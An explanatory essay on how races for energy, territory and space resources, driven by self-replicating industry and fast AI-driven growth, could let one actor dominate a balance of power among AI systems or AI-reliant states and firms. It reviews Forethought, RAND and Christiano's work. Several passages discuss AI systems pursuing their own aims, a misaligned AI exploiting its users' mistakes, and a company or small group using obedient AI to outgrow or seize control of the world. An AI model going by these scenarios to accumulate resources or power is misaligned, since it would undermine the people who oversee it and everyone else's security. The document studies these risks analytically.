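# Races for energy, territory and space resources and the balance of power among AI systems

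## What a balance of power among AI systems is, and how new resources could upset it

A balance of power exists when several independent actors coexist and none is strong enough to subdue the rest. Historians mostly use the term for states, but it can also describe a future in which the main actors are very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or governments and companies that rely on such systems for their research, industry and defence. For example, one bloc might rely on AI trained to serve a particular government, another might rely on AI built by a private firm, and a third might consist of AI systems with aims of their own. They would want different futures, and none could impose its wishes on the others.

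Rough parity here means that no actor can defeat the others, or dictate to them, without losses it would find unacceptable. Even a country with a tenth of its neighbour's output is in rough parity with it if the neighbour would lose more by invading than it would gain. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposite condition "decisive strategic advantage". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes his definition: a lead in technology and other means "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

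Rough parity is an assumption and could fail early. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes a path on which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work) develops far stronger systems so quickly that it becomes a world government in all but name. The note also describes how other countries might prevent this by using threats of war, or of withholding parts needed to make computer chips, to obtain the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). A race for new resources matters mostly if the balance survives this early period.

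### What good security leaves open

Suppose that it does, and that every side has excellent protection against theft, hacking and armed attack, so each keeps what it has. That protection does not settle who gets resources that nobody holds yet.

Suppose actors A and B each own 100 units of industry, and resources worth another 1,000 units are unclaimed. A moves faster and takes 900 units, while B takes 100. B has lost nothing to A and is twice as rich as before, but A now has 1,000 units to B's 200. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about space, where a nation or company that arrived first could come "to utterly dominate others without ever engaging in military actions", perhaps without making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

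Whether B remains safe is less clear. At the outset, an attack on B would have used up 60 units, or 60 per cent of everything A owned. Even if B doubles its defences along with its wealth, so that an attack uses up 120 units, A would now lose only 12 per cent. Rough parity is defined by the losses an attacker would accept, and a richer attacker can accept larger ones. B's safety would then depend on how many resources defence takes compared with attack. If defence takes far fewer, A could outgrow B tenfold and still be unable to conquer it.

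B might also not care, because an actor that wants only to live securely and well may be content with 200 units. Forethought suggests that decision-makers might worry less about their relative share when resources are very abundant. But an actor that wants as much of the universe as possible arranged according to its values would have lost most of what it hoped for, even if its home were safe.

### Why an early start could matter so much

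People have usually been slow to use new land and energy because workers and machines are scarce. Self-replicating industry would remove much of this constraint. It would consist of machines, factories and power plants that can together build copies of themselves with little or no human labour. Forethought describes AI and robots extracting materials, making parts, assembling more robots, building new factories and power stations, and producing the chips that control the robots. No such industry exists. In today's factories, human labour always becomes the bottleneck if owners add machines without adding workers.

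The speed of such an industry is best expressed as its doubling time, the time it takes to double in size. An industry of initial size N₀ and doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. Two actors who start from identical factories, one of them later by a delay L, therefore differ in size by a factor of 2^(L/T) once both are growing. A delay matters only in proportion to the doubling time:

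| Doubling time | Size ratio after a one-year delay | Early starter's share when a common pool runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | 1.017 | just over 50% |
| 1 year | 2 | 67% |
| 1 month | 4,096 | more than 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that both sides grow at the same steady rate, that the late starter cannot catch up by copying better methods, and that nobody interferes. Each of these assumptions is disputable, but the table shows how two actors that are equal today could become very unequal only because one starts earlier.

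### Three arenas and their size

The unclaimed resources lie in three regions, each vastly larger than the one before: Earth and its nearby orbits, the solar system, and other stars. Energy is the simplest common measure for comparing them.

Astronomers put the Sun's output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, the value in the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). The resolution also lists the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre, and Earth's equatorial radius, 6.378 million metres. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πr², or about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Multiplying this area by the strength of sunlight gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts reaching Earth. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that world energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025.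 Spread over the 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, that is about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

| | Power in watts | Multiple of present human use | Doublings from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | 44 |

Earth catches a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. (Forethought gives "around two-billionths", which is about four times too high, though the error doesn't affect its argument.) According to the Energy Institute, world energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, a doubling time of about 41 years. At that pace, 44 doublings would take about 1,800 years, compared with 44 years if supply doubled every year.

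On Earth, states already claim nearly all the land. The high seas, orbits and unused sunlight remain open, as do sites and minerals whose future worth their owners have not noticed. Forethought suggests that a leader might move early by making exclusive deals for good power-generation sites, buying land and rare materials before others see their importance, or building huge solar farms at sea. It estimates that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would be enough to raise world energy use a hundredfold. But energy use ends as heat, which limits how far it can grow on Earth. Forethought calculates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees, so even with fusion, growth on the ground could not continue indefinitely.

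The solar system has no such ceiling at any scale near present use, and its asteroids, moons and planets hold far more of many materials than people can reach on Earth. To capture its energy, writers usually envisage a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with material from a dismantled planet. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recounts that he sketched a hollow sphere for our own system, two to three metres thick and made from Jupiter, but soon clarified that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he meant many separate objects. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) explains that a single rigid sphere would drift out of place because of gravity and the pressure of sunlight, and that it would buckle.

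Unlike a sphere, a swarm works from the first collector onward, and its builders can use part of the energy it gathers to make more collectors, which matters in a race. A swarm that caught only one millionth of the Sun's light would gather about 2,200 times the sunlight that falls on the whole Earth, before conversion losses. Several rivals could each have collectors around the same star, since nothing in the physics limits a swarm to one owner.

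Other stars are by far the largest arena. Forethought estimates that about 10 billion galaxies could be within reach, with around 100 billion stars each, or 10²¹ stars in all. Reaching them depends heavily on success in the solar system. Forethought's paper estimates that less than a minute of the Sun's output would accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light. The relativistic formula for kinetic energy gives about 14 seconds. Humanity's present energy supply would need about nine million years to deliver the same amount. Neither the 14 seconds nor the nine million years includes losses or the energy to slow the probes on arrival.

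### What a race might do

An early start in self-replicating industry, or in space, might compound until one actor dominated the rest. Rivals might be able to avoid this by agreeing in advance on shares (who gets which part of the unclaimed resources) or on an expansion cap (a limit on how fast each may grow), and then enforcing the agreement. A larger advantage from an early start would make such an agreement more necessary but also harder to reach, and would increase what each rival could gain by breaking it.

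A race could upset the balance in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A race for new resources could create dominance where there was none. This requires a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which an actor with a modest lead captures a much larger share of the new resources than its share of present power. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, which treats growth on Earth as a separate route to dominance, gives the example of a country with 60 per cent of world output that takes more than 90 per cent of the solar system. The essay considers such a dynamic plausible but does not settle whether it would occur. First-mover advantages would make it more likely. However, rivals who foresee the race have strong reason to claim shares that match their present power, 60 and 40 per cent in this example, which would leave their relative strength unchanged.

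A race could also make a temporary lead permanent, even if each side takes resources strictly in proportion to its existing power. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Forethought argues that, if nothing else happens, the country will eventually reach the limits of technology, the others will catch up, and the lead will vanish. But if it takes 90 per cent of the solar system while it is ahead, the others will still have only a tenth of the resources after they have learned everything it knows. Forethought compares this to Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and which remains powerful largely because of that land. The parallel is loose, since people already lived on the land that Russia took, often by force. The effect is also milder under rough parity, because freezing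 a 55 to 45 split would preserve the balance. The danger is that a race begins during a brief period when one side is well ahead.

Finally, a race could provoke a preventive attack, which is a strike against a rival now because it is likely to be too strong later. In its note on world government, Forethought expects that countries outside a leading AI project, fearing domination, would become more likely to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch physical strikes. A preventive attack requires only a belief, possibly mistaken, that the leader is about to pull away. The essay on outgrowing the world expressly does not consider military intervention, so its conclusions describe a race in which no one uses force to stop the leader. But the prospect of intervention is one of the few things that might restrain a leader. Forethought notes that if international law clearly forbade exclusive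 grabs in space, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

### Evidence about stand-ins

Nearly all the evidence on this subject concerns states, firms or abstract agents, so applying it to AI systems is an inference. For example, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economic bloc to determine when the leader's gains compound so strongly that the follower can no longer catch up. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely. It leaves out misuse, loss of control and failures of alignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It treats AI as equipment that a bloc owns, not as a party with its own interests. Bargaining theory concerns idealised players, and history concerns people and their governments. There are experiments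 with AI agents, but they are small games with little at stake.

AI systems might behave differently from all of these. Forethought describes automated armies that a treaty could verifiably restrain, negotiators that forget a rival's secrets once the talks are over, and irrevocable commitments to retaliate. Some of this would make a division of resources easier to keep than any treaty between states has been. But an irrevocable threat could not be withdrawn if someone misjudged what would trigger it. The energy figures apply however AI systems behave, since the Sun's output is the same whoever collects it.

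## Economic models: when a lead in growth compounds

An actor that starts first will be ahead of its rivals for a while. Whether it then pulls further ahead depends on how growth rates change with size and how quickly rivals can copy what it has learned.

### Growth at equal rates

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world puts the doubling time of national output at about 30 years. If two economies grow by the same percentage, the ratio of their outputs stays constant, so a country with eight times the output of another will still have eight times its output a century later.

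If two rivals' industries grow at the same rate, a head start keeps the leader's industry larger by a constant factor of 2^(L/T), where L is the lead and T is the doubling time. A six-month lead gives a factor of 1.4 if industry doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. At today's doubling time of 30 years, it gives an advantage of about 1 per cent. A factor of 64 may be enough for dominance, even without growing further.

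The gap keeps widening only if the leader keeps growing at a higher rate than everyone else. When growth is slow, a higher rate takes a long time to matter. A country growing at 5 per cent a year needs about 72 years to double its size relative to one growing at 4 per cent. If the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, it needs 10 years.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Forethought argues that AGI would automatically give the larger economy a higher growth rate. With AGI and capable robots, a country could turn its output into labour as well as machines, and that labour would produce more output, which would buy more labour. If each machine stayed as productive as before, this loop would give fast exponential growth. But a larger economy can also pay for more research, which makes each machine more productive, so the growth rate rises over time and growth becomes superexponential. Davidson notes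 that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much.

The essay uses a simple equation for it, in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

An economy on this curve grows at a rate of kY at every moment, so one twice as large has twice the growth rate. If economies A and B have sizes of 60 and 40 and k is 0.0005, A starts out growing at 3 per cent a year and B at 2 per cent.

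| Year | A | B | A's share | A's growth per year | B's growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% | 5% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% | 5.9% |

Most of the change comes in the last few years. B never shrinks, and by year 33 it is almost three times as rich as when it started.

A few months after year 33 the equation gives A an infinite output, which is impossible, so growth must meet some limit before then. How unequal the two become depends on when. The equation implies that 1/Y falls by the same amount each year for both economies, so the difference between 1/Y for A and 1/Y for B stays fixed. If r is the starting ratio and A has grown by a factor G, the ratio between them is therefore

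1 + G(r − 1)

The result does not depend on the constant k. If A starts at 60 and B at 40, A is 6 times B's size once A has grown tenfold, and 51 times B's size once A has grown a hundredfold. If they start at 51 and 49, about as close to parity as real actors could measure, A is only 1.4 times B's size after growing tenfold, but 5 times after a hundredfold and 42 times after a thousandfold. Exactly equal economies would stay equal, but any small disturbance would grow, and it would become larger the more room there is for expansion.

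### Trade and dependence on others

The equation treats each economy as closed. Forethought's first objection to its own argument is that countries trade, and economies that trade freely grow more like a single unit. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could form a trading bloc with the other 75 per cent and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others and still outgrow them.

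Davidson thinks one actor might well pass this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Eight times the current American share of 25 per cent would exceed 100 per cent, so the comparison works only if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75, which gives a share of 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

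The threshold of one half also assumes that everyone outside the leading bloc trades with one another. An actor with 40 per cent could outgrow two rivals with 30 per cent each if the rivals kept their economies apart, but not if they merged their markets. Open trade therefore lets weaker parties balance against the strongest without a military alliance. They must tolerate depending on each other, however, which may be harder for AI systems or blocs with opposed values than for states that merely compete.

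No country is self-sufficient. The supply chain for computer chips runs through specialised firms in many countries, and a state that stopped trading would have to rediscover, for example, everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Forethought considers a scenario in which a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every few weeks, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten a break to get trade terms that preserved its ability to outgrow the others.

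This answer assumes the loss is the same for everyone. If A began with 60 and B with 40, but only A lost two thirds of its output because B had the irreplaceable firms, A would fall to 20 and B would pull away. Davidson has since acknowledged the related difficulty that firms such as ASML could demand a large part of the profits in return for their help, or wait six months and deal with the leader's rival.

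### Technological diffusion

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from the leader to others. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computation used, and Forethought believes that even this made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to an AI system can train their own on its outputs. A leader that sells chips, phones or robots can hardly stop a rival from obtaining one and taking it apart.

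If two economies copied each other's research completely and immediately, superexponential growth would not make them diverge. Both would benefit from all the research, so they would grow at the same rate, set by their combined output, and a 60 to 40 split would stay at 60 to 40.

But copying takes time. Suppose a follower always uses the leader's technology after a fixed delay and its output is otherwise the same. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's settles at 2^(D/T), where D is the copying delay and T is the time the economies take to double. If they double every 30 years, a five-year delay leaves the follower's output about 11 per cent below the leader's, a tolerable gap. If they double every year, the same delay gives the leader 32 times the follower's output. To preserve rough parity, copying has to speed up about as much as growth does.

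Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, doubts that rivals could catch up by copying a leader whose progress AI had greatly accelerated. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue that a decisive lead was possible even if AI progressed gradually. He later added a note saying that the original argument contained a big mistake, but he drew on its discussion of leaks and spies when he replied to Davidson in 2025. He argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If AI made a leader's technical progress a hundred times faster, rival engineers would still need months or years to understand a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. There would also be less to steal from people, because few humans would know the important secrets.

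Davidson replied that copying should speed up too, since a copier with good AI has the product to work from and so faces an easier problem than the original inventor. Kokotajlo was imagining a follower without comparable AI, whereas Davidson was imagining one whose AI was nearly as good, or which could hire the leader's. Davidson then conceded that copying could be too slow to help during a rapid burst of software progress, when he estimated that a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, all thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. But he argued that the burst would end, other countries would obtain similar AI, and they would have time to recover if industry still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the useful industry by then.

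So they disagree largely about whether industry does most of its growing while the leader still has better AI, or afterwards. Neither has data on this. If the actors start out roughly equal, with AI of similar quality, Davidson's picture fits better, since each of them could copy at machine speed.

There are also commercial reasons to expect diffusion. A country that leads in AI will have plenty of cognitive labour but only a minority of the world's workers, factories and raw materials, so its companies can earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad. In Forethought's example, AI from American companies teaches German workers to make robots with existing German machines. The new factories and robots are then in Germany, where the government can tax them and each generation of robots builds the next. Kokotajlo replied that European empires also built mines, railways and plantations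 on other people's land, but that the inhabitants did not end up in control of them.

To prevent diffusion, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, lowering its own income in order to lower everyone else's by more. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, which the United States as now governed would find difficult, partly because its companies compete and partly because many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He says it could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the state, or if a bloc of allies extended today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow its authoritarian rivals. A single AI system that ran a whole economy would resemble the small group, because it would have no competing exporters to restrain.

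### The danger of setting a precedent

Members of a winning bloc might also hesitate because they could be outgrown next. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds, only two people would be left in the bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that stops anyone from outgrowing the others.

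Davidson doubts that this would hold them back. People stage coups even though each coup makes the next one more likely. A bloc might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could claim for itself, or its members might use AI to commit themselves to never splitting again. And if the winner is one country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. The last argument is persuasive for states, but a coalition of AI systems with different aims has no government above it, so it would depend on binding commitments that nobody has shown to be possible.

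### One company against the world

Davidson also asks whether a company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need to monopolize the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research before its competitors do and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before someone else caught up, it would have a few months or years to acquire more physical capital (factories, machines, buildings) than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. No company could buy that much, so it would have to start with less and use it to build more.

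Suppose it begins with $1 trillion and has nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with 2⁹, or 512, times as much, or $512 trillion. If its capital doubles once a year, it ends with only about $1.7 trillion. The example leaves out any growth in the rest of the world's capital and assumes that no government intervenes, although governments would have strong reasons to.

In the original essay, Davidson bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI and expected a doubling time of about a year at that point. He later added that the nine months should start after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing more chips. By then the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots, so he now finds the scenario more plausible, though still unlikely. Diffusion is less of an obstacle for a company than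 for a country, because a company can decline sales that would help its rivals.

### Why the date of a division matters

Forethought separately argues that even a proportional division of new resources would make a temporary lead permanent. This argument does not depend on the growth equation, but the shares would depend on the date of the division. If A and B in the table above divided the solar system proportionally in year 0, B would get 40 per cent. In year 30 it would get 14 per cent, and in year 33 about 2 per cent. Before a division, B can recover by copying A's technology. Afterwards, copying raises B's output per unit of resources to A's level, but B still has fewer resources. An actor that expects to fall behind for a time should therefore want to settle shares early, and one that expects to pull ahead should want to wait.

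A leader would enlarge its lead only by taking more than its proportional share of resources, which its rivals have reason to resist. Davidson suggests that it might overcome their resistance by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. The leader might also reach the resources so far ahead of its rivals that they could not follow, though whether it could depends more on physics than on economics.

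### The case for stable shares

A more optimistic argument is that followers can do whatever leaders do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world containing AI systems whose aims differ from those of their makers. He assumes that whatever strategy such a system uses to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and positions useful for almost any purpose. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and both would win, which is impossible.

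In a race for resources, this assumption implies that rivals with different values should behave alike until the race is over. Each builds factories, improves its technology and launches collectors, and they differ only in how they eventually use the resources they gain. Rivals that start with equal shares should therefore end with roughly equal shares.

Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument and does not claim to have established it. The growth models show one case where it can fail. If industry grows exponentially and all actors start at the same time, an actor with 40 per cent can copy each step of an actor with 60 per cent and keep its 40 per cent. Under superexponential growth, it can copy every step and still end with 2 per cent, because the same strategy works better at a larger scale. The smaller actor could restore its position only by trading or merging with others, or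 by learning from the leader.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Christiano's essay, raised objections about the actors themselves. Humans may be unable to use a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. An AI system that defers to its users' short-term wishes will inherit their mistakes, and a rival system that pursues its own long-term aims will exploit those mistakes. Some actors also care more about the distant future and will invest more in it. Christiano expects this to give them a one-time advantage rather than a growing one, but Dai pointed out that a one-time advantage could still deprive the others of much of what the universe has to offer. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to AI systems that seem like a good idea at the time.

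These objections apply mainly to a contest between humans and AI systems. If every party is a capable AI system or relies fully on one, poor understanding is less likely to be the problem, and differences in starting size, starting date and patience matter more.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument rests on one equation and a series of judgements. Sytsma's model for RAND is more elaborate and includes diffusion from the start. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of technology (Δx), how widely each bloc has put AI to work (Δz), hardware such as chips and data centres (Δh), and income per head (Δy). In some runs it also tracks a gap in ordinary capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

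In slightly simplified form, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in Δx = φ + λₓΔx + βΔz
- change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λ_zΔz − (a penalty if Δz exceeds Δh)
- change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λₕΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means that the gap closes, because techniques spread, markets fill up or the follower builds its own data centres; at −0.14, half of a gap disappears in about five years. A positive λₓ means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, which Sytsma calls an intelligence-explosion dynamic. The remaining terms link the gaps. The term β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, ρ how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

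A lead can compound in this model even though technology spreads to the follower. When hardware is plentiful and both λₓ and λ_z are negative, the gaps widen if

βρ > λₓλ_z

The left side is the strength of a loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close gaps. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about a fifth a year if left alone, which makes the right side 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the left side is 0.81 and the gaps widen. In another, the forces that close gaps are a little stronger, which makes the right side 0.0625, and the loop is very weak, with a left side of 0.005, so the lead disappears.

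A shortage of chips or electricity interrupts this loop, because the leader cannot use its AI more widely than its hardware allows. But the shortage may create another loop, in which the leader's extra income buys hardware, the hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology and raises income again. The gaps then widen if βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ). Scarce hardware can thus protect the leader instead of helping the follower. Difficulty raising capital slows investment, which delays the income gap but does not reverse it.

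Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn randomly from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the gap closed in 20.0 to 23.6 per cent of runs, and the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 38.8 to 62.0 per cent. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer, which would hardly disturb a balance of power. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but had little effect on how often gaps closed.

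AI progress reinforced itself (a positive λₓ) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 per cent. These runs took about ten years on average. The other 82 were slower. Of these, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from the loop between use and technology alone.

### How much the ranges decide

These percentages depend heavily on the range from which Sytsma drew λₓ. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so 62.5 per cent of draws are positive. With the ranges he chose for the other values, a positive λₓ always widens the gaps. At most about 37.5 per cent of the runs could therefore have converged, and more than half of those did.

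About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λₓ and about 1,500 a negative one. About 78 per cent of the first group reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the second. The model therefore usually produces dominance if a lead in AI speeds up the leader's progress more than diffusion slows it, and rarely does otherwise. The overall figure of roughly half is an average of the two groups and reflects the width of the range.

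The evidence for the positive part of the range is thin. Sytsma could use studies of how fast research loses its value for the lower end. He based the upper end on estimates that six months of AI software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power, and that automated research could make this progress three to six times faster. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives diffusion, which gave him a value of about 0.5. At that value, a 10 per cent lead in technology becomes a hundredfold lead in just under eight years, even with the other feedbacks turned off, compared with 39 years at 0.1.

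This step seems to contain a mistake. The calculation gives a steady rate at which the leader would draw ahead, but the model multiplies λₓ by the size of the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and for smaller leads the steady rate is faster. At the top of the range, the follower would still fall far behind after the correction, since steady widening at about 0.5 a year also produces a hundredfold gap in roughly nine years. But this would happen only if the leader alone had automated research for all that time, and the feedback would no longer come from the lead itself.

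Sytsma says there is no historical precedent for β and ρ, the values behind the loop between use and technology, and he draws them from between 0 and 1. He presents the results as a description of possible regimes, not as a forecast.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective one, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies the leader needs to build more hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of third countries' markets.

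| Policy and strength | Hundredfold gap averted, self-reinforcing AI progress | Hundredfold gap averted, no self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where AI progress reinforced itself and denial failed, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Starting strong denial earlier prevented the gap in about a quarter of these cases. Where progress did not reinforce itself, timing mattered less, and strong denial worked over a fairly wide range of starting points.

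The contrast between the columns is plausible, because chip controls act on hardware and deployment while the self-reinforcing process happens in research. Its size, though, depends heavily on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Weak, medium and strong denial lower λₓ by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. If positive values are spread evenly up to 0.50, these reductions would turn 4, 8 and 12 per cent of them negative, and denial averted 3.0, 6.2 and 11.5 per cent of cases. A policy that cut more deeply into the leader's research would presumably have averted more. The second column is based on only about 80 runs. The model also assumes that the follower can impose the same controls whatever its size, although a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may have little left that the leader needs to buy.

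The model also leaves out much that matters in a race over new resources, including space resources and unclaimed resources of any kind. Each bloc builds hardware with its income, and the leader does not make hardware scarcer for the follower by building first. The equations therefore cannot represent an actor worsening its rival's position by taking the best sites for power stations. The model also sets no upper limit on the gaps. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the follower fell further behind, some of the gaps that grow endlessly in the model would instead become large but stable.

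Income per head is also a poor measure of relative power when blocs differ in size. A bloc of 30 million people with a hundred times the income per head of a bloc of 1.4 billion would have only about twice its total output. AI systems have no population in the ordinary sense, so total industry would be the more natural measure for a contest among them.

The model has only two blocs, so weaker parties cannot combine against the leader, and it includes no explicit trade in goods or services between the two. A third bloc could change the results considerably, because in Davidson's argument the weaker parties' best protection is to trade with one another. The model also omits war, including a preventive attack by a follower whose export controls were failing and the restraint that the prospect of such an attack might impose on the leader. Sytsma does not claim that a large economic lead allows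 the leader to coerce anyone, and at present it often does not. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it.

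## Engineering estimates: how fast self-replicating industry could grow on Earth and around the Sun

The economic models take the speed of growth as given. Engineers try to estimate it by working out how long a set of mines, factories and power plants would need to build a copy of itself.

### What an industry has to copy

To double, an industry must double everything it depends on: mines, refineries, parts factories, power stations, chip plants, and the robots that assemble and repair the rest. These depend on one another. For example, a steel mill needs electricity and a power station needs steel.

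Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has written a series of essays on how fast self-replicating industry could grow. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), he compares sectors by payback time, which is how long a sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it draws from other sectors. The sector with the longest payback time limits the growth of the whole economy. If solar farms have a payback time of one year, solar capacity can grow at a continuous rate of at most 100 per cent a year, and an industry that runs on it cannot keep doubling in less than about eight months. Binder finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

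An input that the industry cannot make at all sets a much harder limit. Suppose machines on Mercury make all their own components except for a billionth of their mass, which has to come from Earth. Turning the planet's 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms into more machines would then take 330 billion tonnes of imports. A space industry therefore has to make practically everything itself before it can grow very far, and until it does, whoever supplies the missing input can stop its growth.

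A single slow input can limit how fast a replicator copies itself, as one of the oldest detailed designs shows. In 1980 NASA designed a self-replicating lunar factory, and that same year Robert Freitas used the design as a basis for a fusion-powered space probe that could copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, report that Freitas's replicator would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to make one copy, largely because it would gather fuel so slowly. They call his assumptions extraordinarily conservative. If industry doubled every 500 years, a decade's head start would make it only about 1 per cent larger than a rival's.

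### Doubling times on Earth

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). It assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but that every other technique stays as it is today. Binder then calculates the "Von Neumann growth rate", the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. For an economy that makes only one kind of good, the formula would be:

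growth rate = (yearly output − inputs used up − wear) / value of equipment

Suppose a hypothetical industrial complex worth $1 billion makes $1.5 billion of goods a year. It uses $0.7 billion of these as steel, power and parts, and another $0.1 billion to replace worn-out machines. If the remaining $0.7 billion goes into expansion, the complex grows at a continuous rate of 70 per cent a year and doubles in about a year.

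The real calculation uses tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another, and data on their equipment and how fast it wears out, to find the mix of industries that would grow fastest. That mix has far more machinery, metal production and construction than the present economy and far fewer services. With factories running at the pace of a national emergency, this economy would grow at a rate of 0.788 a year and double in just under 11 months.

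Labour hardly slows this growth. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. Working almost around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers. That is far less certain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, and factories run no harder than they do now, the economy doubles in slightly over two years.

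Binder tests several other things that might slow growth. Companies would have to mine poorer ores, which might require two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper or nickel, but this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. A fully electric economy grows significantly more slowly, although the gap narrows if solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper.

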